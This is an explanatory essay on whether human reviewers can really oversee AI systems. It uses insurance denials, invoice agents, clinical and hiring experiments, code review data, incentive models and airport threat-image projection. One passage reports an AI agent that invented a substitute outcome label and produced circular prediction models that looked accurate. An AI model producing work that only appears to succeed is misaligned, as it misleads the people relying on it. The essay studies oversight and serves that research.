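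One of those lawsuits, a proposed class action in a federal court in California, is still going. The plaintiffs mainly allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used the algorithm to deny thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed. He dismissed the claims for denial of benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had not evaluated their claims. Courthouse News notes that a ruling at that stage does not decide who is right.

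By August 2026 the case had two named plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to file their argument for a class action and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to reply. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

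If the reporters are right that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, the doctors fail the test of epistemic access, even if they had the power to refuse. Nobody can learn much about a patient in that time, though some denials may have received several minutes while others went through in bulk. A defender of the system could argue that a mismatch between two codes needs no medical judgement, so a longer look would add nothing. That might be a good reason to automate the denial, but the doctor's click would still not be oversight, because the doctor would have nothing to decide.

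### The loan officer and the recruiting director

The bank staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had the opposite problem. They often knew something relevant, but the software gave them few ways to add it or change the result. For example, two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem, and thought the system's decision did not fully reflect those circumstances. Another banker said customers ask her, not the system, why they were turned down.

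A loan officer who can question a decision but can't correct or stop it does not oversee it. She might still contribute to oversight of the system as a whole. If the bank collected her reports about disaster-related bankruptcies and changed its lending rules in response, she would have some influence over next year's loans, but the customer in front of her would still leave without a loan.

The recruiting director had the authority to choose a different candidate from the one the AI recommended, but he had to explain himself to his team when he did. He said choosing someone else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Disagreeing with the AI takes time that agreeing doesn't, and it may lose him some goodwill, so he will probably do it only when he feels surest.

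Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let an output stand even when she knows it is wrong. They also point out that having to explain oneself can make a person more careful. Some overrides do deserve scrutiny, since a prejudiced recruiter could use them to reject good candidates. The problem is requiring reasons only for overrides. A company could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the AI. Disagreeing would then take no more work than agreeing, and a recruiter who approved everything would also have to explain why.

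### What override rates can show

To prove that its oversight is real, a company may point to its override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers reject or change. The rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. This table shows four hypothetical weeks at the invoice desk, each with 400 drafts.

| | Bad drafts | Overrides | Override rate | Bad drafts missed | Good drafts rejected |
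|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewer | 4 | 4 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Poor agent, inattentive reviewer | 40 | 4 | 1% | 36 | 0 |
| Poor agent, careful reviewer | 40 | 40 | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Good agent, distrustful reviewer | 4 | 40 | 10% | 0 | 36 |

A reviewer who overrides 1 percent of an AI agent's decisions may be overseeing it well one week and badly the next. The rate might be low because the agent is good, because the reviewer has stopped checking its work, or because every override requires filling in a form. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, can also lower the rate.

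High rates are just as ambiguous. The third reviewer protects the company from a bad agent, while the fourth mostly delays payments to honest suppliers. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs to feel "needed". *Keeping an Eye on AI* points out that intervention can introduce errors, and the fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did worse than the AI on the cases where it was most confident. A high rate may also reflect a sensible division of work, because a company that sends its staff only the doubtful cases should expect them to disagree more often.

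To tell these weeks apart, someone has to find out which drafts were actually bad. An auditor who checked 50 approved drafts at random would find no bad ones in the first week and, on average, four or five in the second. Checking the rejected drafts would distinguish the third week from the fourth, since 36 of the 40 were bad in one and only 4 in the other. With such audits, the override rate can serve as a warning. If an update makes the agent worse and the rate doesn't change, the manager has probably stopped checking.

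### Whether requiring oversight makes things worse

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. Sterz and colleagues report that he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. But the evidence suggests that people often supervise these systems poorly, accepting wrong outputs and overriding right ones, and that measures such as training or confidence scores help inconsistently. Requiring oversight may therefore protect nobody while making a flawed system look acceptable. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

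When a reviewer can't see what she needs to check, the harm depends on what the company would have done without her. Suppose the finance director knows that the agent sometimes copies the wrong bank details, and accepts this because the manager checks every payment. Without the manager's check, the director would have made the project lead fix the problem. If the manager can't see the account number, the company is worse off than if it had no reviewer.

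Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is more mixed. In some studies, operators did catch the errors of automated systems, and researchers are learning what helps them do so. One promising method has the AI propose a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Limiting people to these sets made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. Sterz and colleagues also think clear conditions would help lawmakers write better rules.

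This is a good answer to anyone who thinks oversight can never work, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. The fact that people can catch errors under good conditions is little evidence that a company's own manager can catch them with 45 seconds per invoice. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which defends human oversight, agrees that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control. Passi and Singh would put more of the burden on the firms that build and deploy agents. These firms should provide usable controls and records, and give overseers the time, training and authority to act on what they find.

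Another reply is to move much of the oversight to before the agent starts work, since approving every action is impractical and later review can come too late. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that a person first set rules, limits and values, and decide when the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, that person would inspect what the agent did and revise the rules.

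The invoice agent could have had a rule to take bank details only from the supplier records and hold any payment where the invoice gave a different account. That would have stopped the £18,400 payment without anyone having to spot a changed number among 400 drafts. But someone has to think of the rule first, and a fraudster who had already got a false account into the supplier records would get past it. Baum and colleagues list the illusion of control among the objections their own proposal has to answer. Green's demand is reasonable here too. Before the manager gives up any of her checks, the company could run the rules on last year's invoices, with the known frauds left in.

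## Why reviewers miss AI errors

Suppose the company fixes the manager's screen to show the account number on each invoice next to the one in the supplier records. She now has the information she needs to catch the fraud. The common argument's third premise is that she will notice it among 400 drafts that are nearly all correct.

### Automation bias, complacency and overload

Automation bias can lead people to trust a machine over other available evidence, both when it suggests something and when it flags nothing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the resulting mistakes errors of commission and omission. The manager makes an error of commission if she follows wrong advice, such as a draft that would pay the fraudster. She makes an error of omission if she misses the fake invoice because the agent, which marks suspicious invoices in red, left it unmarked.

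Errors of commission are easier to stage in an experiment than errors of omission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy with the general public. It could not measure omissions because participants had no chance to correct anything before seeing the AI's advice. At an invoice desk, where the agent passes most invoices without comment, omissions could easily be the bigger problem.

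Complacency is closely related to automation bias. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey described complacency as relying on automated advice and bias as adopting that advice without checking it independently, and traced both to how people divide their attention. A complacent manager stops looking closely because the agent has been right for months, while a manager with automation bias may see that the account number has changed and still trust the green tick.

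Overload can make a manager miss errors even if she doesn't trust the agent at all. If she has 45 seconds for each draft, she will miss things that she would have caught in three minutes. Extra time should help an overloaded manager, but it may do little for one who has already decided that the agent is right.

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice from the AI. *Trusting the Tool* calls this disuse and notes that false alarms often cause it.

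### Measuring calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance means relying on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. The audits used to interpret an override rate can also measure calibrated reliance. For example, in a hypothetical week there are 380 good drafts and 20 bad ones.

| | Manager approves | Manager rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is right | 361 (good advice used) | 19 (good advice wasted) |
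| Draft is wrong | 12 (error missed) | 8 (error caught) |

The manager approves 95 percent of the good drafts and 60 percent of the bad ones. With perfect calibration, those figures would be 100 and 0. If the two figures were equal, her decisions would not depend on whether a draft was good, however often she disagreed with the agent.

She gets 369 of the 400 right, fewer than the 380 she would get right by signing everything. But if a bad payment costs £2,000 and a delay costs £40, as in the earlier example, her checking saves the company about £15,000 that week.

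The table can't show why she missed the 12 bad drafts. She might have missed some without any AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. This measure counts cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. To use it, the company would have to record the manager's judgement before showing her the agent's.

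### Doctors with flawed advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with the usual medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

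Doctors offered unaltered AI advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70 percent of doctors in each group did so, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

Only half the cases contained errors, so if those cases account for the whole difference, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on them than the other group. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone. Part of the gap could reflect the good advice that only the other group received, which even a doctor who ignored the flawed advice would have lacked.

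Other experiments suggest that wrong AI advice makes reviewers less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy to well below baseline. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

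Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that didn't find it all used experts on tasks that suited their work. But Qazi's doctors and Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias even though they were experts doing something close to their own jobs, so expertise protects reviewers only partly at best.

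Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot from the notes of doctors who didn't. The doctors were therefore probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but this doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

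Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with access had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The confident fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had a similar problem. If a company simply tells its staff to be more sceptical, they may therefore reject as much good advice as bad.

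### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

In a much larger experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals ignored most of an AI system's advice but still picked up its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

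About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI system, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, though neither had much influence on any single choice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias.

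The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair system did not, and those advised by the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. A recruiter who rejects nearly half of an AI system's recommendations would look very independent to an auditor, but a small push in the same direction on every decision can still change who gets the jobs.

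The follow-up interviews suggest that inattention wasn't the only problem. The 13 professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. A recruiter may notice that a system favors men and still accept its recommendation because nobody has told her to treat the bias as an error.

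### Knowledge workers with an AI agent

The errors in these experiments were fairly self-contained, such as a wrong diagnosis or a biased grade. When an agent produces a whole piece of work, the error can be hidden several steps before the final result. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company work with an agent for half an hour. Their task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

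The data did not record who had left, and the instructions stated this. When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it invented a substitute. For example, it might label everyone with long hours and few meetings as a leaver, then "predict" that label from hours and meetings. The model scores above 90 percent because it reproduces the agent's own rule, so the score does not show whether it can predict who will leave.

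Participants handed in 20 notebooks, of which 15 contained a trained model, and 11 of those models were circular. Two of the eight participants with more data-science expertise recognised the circularity in their own model, but none of the novices did. Participants who trusted AI more were also more confident in their results (a rank correlation of 0.68), but graders did not rate their work higher.

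The people who understood their work best finished less of it, with notebooks that were 30 percent complete on average, compared with 76 percent for the rest. Expertise did not help those who handed everything over to AI, and three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them gave the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

A study of twenty people from one company can't show how common any of this is, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses. Participants also had only half an hour for a task that job applicants had several days to do. But tight deadlines are common at work, and people facing them have to make the same choice between finishing the work and understanding it.

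*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, in which 70 percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. Such a comparison can confirm a date or a quotation, but it doesn't work for a new analysis of a company's own data because there is nothing online to compare it with.

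### When output doubles

Even a reviewer who relies on AI exactly as much as they should has limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to reviewers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the software, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the product. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

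| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. He et al. credit AI with a smaller gain, about 1.5 times on their more cautious estimate, but reviewers had to handle the whole increase. The company's total volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

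The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and given less of it to the extra work. Some approvals without comment may still have followed a careful reading, since good code needs no comment.

Despite all this, the usual signs of quality barely changed. The share of changes that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because reverts should have jumped if reviewers had been the only thing stopping a large amount of broken code.

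The flat rates are much weaker evidence that the reviewing was still good. The merge rate partly measures how willing reviewers are to approve, so it can stay high if they become more lenient. A revert happens only when somebody notices a problem and undoes the change, so the revert rate leaves out faults that nobody has found yet or that someone repairs in a later change, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues also looked for extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change and found no sign of them, but they could not link the fixes to particular files.

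A flat rate can also hide two trends that cancel out. In a hypothetical example, 10 percent of changes are faulty and reviewers miss 30 percent of the faults, so 3 percent of changes go out with a fault. A year later, better AI has cut the faulty share to 5 percent, but hurried reviewers miss 60 percent of the faults, so the rate is still 3 percent. The company would discover that review had worsened only when the AI produced more faults than usual. If the company also released three times as many changes, three times as many faults would reach customers at the same rate.

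This company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' spending on it, so other firms may see smaller increases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without traces of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributors removes that gap, so it may not be general. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell, which suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each line.

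*Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research as inconsistent on whether time pressure also makes people more inclined to believe the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. A company would be wise to treat overload and automation bias as separate problems, because a manager who is both rushed and too trusting needs more than extra time.

### Who does the correcting

AI can add more time to a reviewer's work than it saves the author. Suppose a buyer uses AI to write a purchase order in two minutes instead of ten, but the vague description adds fifteen minutes to the invoice manager's work when the bill arrives. The company loses seven minutes overall, even though the buyer's department reports saving eight.

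Most software developers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported having more changes to review, and felt pressure from newcomers' low-effort AI submissions. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), reviewers described having to work out the purpose of code whose authors had not taken proper responsibility for it. They also found it hard to judge how closely to check code when they didn't know how its author had used AI. One developer complained that leaders "just assume that AI can do something in 40 minutes".

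Some of the extra work also falls on code authors. Another developer in the same study said he could produce five changes a day, but that handling the feedback and looking after all of them held him back. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging, even after adjusting for their size. But developers in *Level Up!* saw repetitive mistakes less often than before and encountered fewer authors who ignored review comments.

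The burden of review seems to fall most heavily on experienced staff. He et al. cite earlier research in which AI-assisted programming concentrated maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. If that is typical, the people best able to find errors have the least time to look for them. Nearly all this evidence comes from software, though, where every change leaves a record, unlike an accountant's quiet rewrite of a colleague's AI-drafted memo.

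### Which remedies reduce errors

A remedy should make people accept fewer wrong suggestions without making them reject more right ones, but many make people reject more of both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on reliance, reports that several remedies either had no effect on appropriate reliance or reduced it.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is one of the better-supported methods. *Trusting the Tool* cites it as a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice, and reports that such designs reduce over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also lists cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive influence. The drawback is that if the manager has to match every invoice herself before she sees the agent's draft, she still does all her old work and then has the draft to check.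 The method makes more sense for a few risky cases, such as any payment to a new account.

Explanations are less dependable. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that they can increase trust in right and wrong suggestions alike. They prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. If the explanation is "This supplier is verified and the amount is consistent with the order", the manager has nothing to check. If she sees the two account numbers side by side, she can check that they match in a second.

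This is probably why showing sources works better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that clickable sources encouraged people to rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. But a source helps only if the reviewer opens it, and opening 400 purchase orders takes time.

Showing doctors how much confidence to place in AI advice may improve their diagnoses. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical confidence rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with a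 confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

The traffic light was based on the average rating of three language models from different families. It should work well when those models can spot the error, as they often may with errors that researchers planted. If all three miss the error, the doctor gets a green light on a wrong diagnosis and has even less reason to question it. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped.

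Splitting a question into smaller parts has worked less well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, with no clear gain where it was wrong. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answer. They showed less sign of over-reliance, but where the AI was right they scored 25.1 points lower than those who saw its top two answers.

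A cheaper remedy is to make corrections easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. This is a further reason not to require paperwork only when reviewers override the AI.

The case for smaller batches is mostly indirect. One participant in the study by Ma and colleagues said that when the agent generated a lot of code at once, it became difficult to understand, let alone fix. Smaller batches should help with that, but they don't reduce the total. A manager who receives 400 invoices in batches of 20 still has 45 seconds for each. In their paper, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside the output target, and deciding in advance which work can go out without human review. If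 a proper check takes three minutes, the manager can check 100 invoices in the five hours available, and the company has to decide what happens to the other 300.

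## What it costs to keep reviewers attentive

With three minutes for each invoice, the manager could open the order behind every draft and compare the account numbers, or she could sign the draft without checking and use the time for something else. In most weeks nobody would know which she had done, because nearly every draft is right. The fourth premise of the common argument is that she has reason to look for errors. The company has to supply that reason, and doing so may cost more as the AI improves.

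### The contracting paradox

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. The rarer the AI's errors, the more an employer must pay for the same vigilance. An employer who can't see how carefully a reviewer checks the AI's work can only pay her for results. When the AI is almost always right, the results are almost the same whether she checks or not, so only a very large reward gives her enough reason to check.

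Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, explains that a company might rationally delay a better AI, rely on it alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey and colleagues reached the last conclusion through different reasoning.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar effect in a model of investment firms. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more to make effort worthwhile. Workers benefit if the firm still wants their effort at the higher pay.

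### The reviewer's choice in symbols

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a reviewer who receives an AI system's output and decides how hard to check it. The model has four parts:

- p is the probability that the AI's output is wrong.
- e is her effort, from 0 (she submits the output unread) to 1.
- q(e) is the probability that she detects and corrects a wrong output. It rises with effort and reaches 1 at full effort.
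- c(e) is what the effort costs her, and it rises faster the harder she works.

The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, so its accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

Suppose she earns R for each correct output and cares only about her average earnings. Her expected payoff is R × (1 − p(1 − q(e))) − c(e). A little more effort raises her pay only in the rare case where the AI was wrong, so she stops adding effort where R × p × q′(e) = c′(e). In the simplest version, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, which gives e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must set R at 0.5/p.

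| AI's error rate (p) | Pay per correct output (R) | Accuracy with no effort | Accuracy with effort of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The effort costs her 0.125 per output in every row. An employer who could see her effort would need to pay her only slightly more than that. An employer who sees only accuracy has to pay 500 in the last row, and gets one more correct output in every 2,000.

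Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends linearly on accuracy and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the expected payment must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. Paying only for a random sample of checked outputs doesn't lower this minimum, because pay still depends linearly on accuracy. The researchers also prove that under any accuracy-based rule where more correct outputs never reduce the reviewer's pay, the expected payment must be at least μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)), where the function μ gives the value she puts on an amount of money. For a reviewer indifferent to risk, this is C log(1/p). As p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, 1/p rises a hundredfold and log(1/p) only triples, but both grow without limit as p approaches zero.

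Fines would be cheaper than rewards. A fine of 500 for each error would motivate the reviewer as much as a reward of 500 for each correct output, and she would seldom have to pay it. But fines aren't possible in the model, where her pay can't fall below zero, and few people would take a reviewing job on those terms.

The second result also has a loophole, because its proof requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knew that p was 0.001 could offer a prize of about 824 for 1,000 outputs without a mistake. In the worked example, that would also produce an effort of 0.5, at an expected cost of 0.5 per output instead of 500. But the employer would have to verify all 1,000 outputs, perhaps by paying someone else to recheck them. The reviewer would also lose the prize about 39 percent of the time, which would deter anyone who dislikes risk.

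### Paying for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose seeding the real work with known errors and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. They call these seeded errors sentinel tasks. If a share ρ of the outputs contains a seeded error and the bonus is b, her effort in the simple version of the model is e = ρb. With 5 percent of outputs seeded and a bonus of 10, her effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, whatever p is. She catches half the seeded errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per output.

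At the invoice desk, 20 of the 400 drafts each week would contain a planted error, such as a false account number, and the manager would catch about 10. In the model, the method works even though she knows in advance how often errors are planted and what the bonus is, as long as she can't tell which drafts contain them.

This keeps the price of the manager's attention constant, but the manager still finds fewer real errors as the AI improves. The bonuses come to about 5 for each real error caught when p is 0.1, about 53 when p is 0.01 and about 526 when p is 0.001. In the last case, the manager would find ten planted errors a week and a real one about every five weeks, and the company still has to decide whether catching that real error is worth the bonuses.

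Yin and colleagues tested the method only on simulated reviewers who respond to pay as strongly as the model predicts, or somewhat less. In one test, based on an American election survey, the method cut the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by about 80 percent. That is useful to a statistician who buys labels for data, but it isn't evidence that an accounts-payable manager would respond to pay as the simulated reviewers did.

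### Four assumptions

In the model, the employer can't observe effort. In practice, the company's software can record whether the manager opened the purchase order and how long it stayed open. Paying for those signs of effort would be much cheaper than paying for accuracy, but a manager paid to open orders might open them all without reading them.

The model also assumes that people work only for money. A salaried reviewer with no bonus would then check nothing, which is too pessimistic, since graders in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues were conscientious. Still, the fact-checking experiment supports the basic mechanism. Participants' pay rose linearly with their accuracy, and Agarwal and colleagues found that they put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The reduction was modest, so the model probably predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

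The seeded errors have to look real. The employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers, or reuse genuine past mistakes, which are harder to recognise as seeded but limited in supply. If the manager can partly recognise seeded drafts, she has less incentive to check the others. For example, if she puts the chance that an ordinary draft is seeded at 4 percent instead of 5, her effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can always spot seeded drafts before making any effort, her effort on ordinary drafts falls to zero.

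Finally, the planted errors must never reach customers. A manager who catches half of them approves ten false payments a week, so the payment system has to cancel every one. The errors she catches can also do harm. If she phones a real supplier about an account number her own company made up, she wastes the supplier's time and perhaps alarms him.

Another difficulty is that a manager at the invoice desk who only approves or rejects drafts could collect all 20 bonuses by rejecting all 400 drafts. The model doesn't cover this case, because its reviewer corrects wrong outputs and never spoils right ones. To prevent it, the company would have to make her say what was wrong with each draft she rejected, or deduct something for rejecting good ones.

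### False threats in airport baggage

Many airports already use seeded errors. A baggage screener's job is much like the manager's, since nearly every bag is harmless. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. This gives screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. Many airports follow an EU rule that screeners who find too few of the false threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

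Screeners at the European airport in that study found 88 percent of the false threats, but they would probably find fewer real ones. When 51 of them rated 600 of the images, they judged 34 percent to be unrealistic. In some, the object seemed to pass through another item in the bag. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65 percent of the images of loose items in trays to be unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of the images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the false threats in bags but keeping some in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to the trays. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more false threats also do better on a certification test.

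There is experimental evidence that seeing more threats improves detection. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners, like people in laboratory experiments, tend to miss rare targets. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how the screeners examined five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many threats. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. A short burst of seeded errors might therefore improve reviewers' detection for a while afterwards.

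Seeding more threats may also lead to more false alarms. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, explain that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and become less willing to report anything, so they miss more threats but raise fewer false alarms. Seeding probably partly reverses both effects. Fatigue seems to matter less, at least over an hour. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found no decline in performance over 60 minutes of simulated screening, with or without breaks, though breaks made the work less distressing.

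The variety of planted errors matters as well as their number. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in bags. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that players found 30 very rare items only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches. They missed the rare items this often even though half of all searches contained something to find. Players of a game aren't trained screeners, but the same could happen at the invoice desk. If every planted error is a changed account number, the manager may become very good at spotting those and still miss a duplicate invoice.

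Running such a programme is harder than designing it. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony to the US Senate, reports that nearly 14 percent of airports provided no results from threat image projection in the 2013 fiscal year. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at most American airports, attributed missing data partly to incompatible software on new X-ray machines, which had left the projection switched off for a long time. The TSA also had local staff send people through checkpoints with forbidden items. When a contractor repeated those tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. A company will probably get inflated scores too if its accounts department plants its own test errors and marks the results.

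According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, the TSA analysed several months of its projection data and concluded in 2017 that the method keeps screeners vigilant but is little help in identifying what training they need.

Using false threats to keep screeners vigilant also doesn't guarantee security. Good Morning America cites an earlier report that undercover government teams got weapons or explosives past US checkpoints in 95 percent of attempts. Tests two years later went better, though lawmakers still called the results poor. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, including the body scanners, so the results can't be compared directly with a score for X-ray images. But unlike randomly placed pictures of guns, they tested checkpoints against people who were trying to get through, as a fraudster would.

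### Making people answer for accuracy

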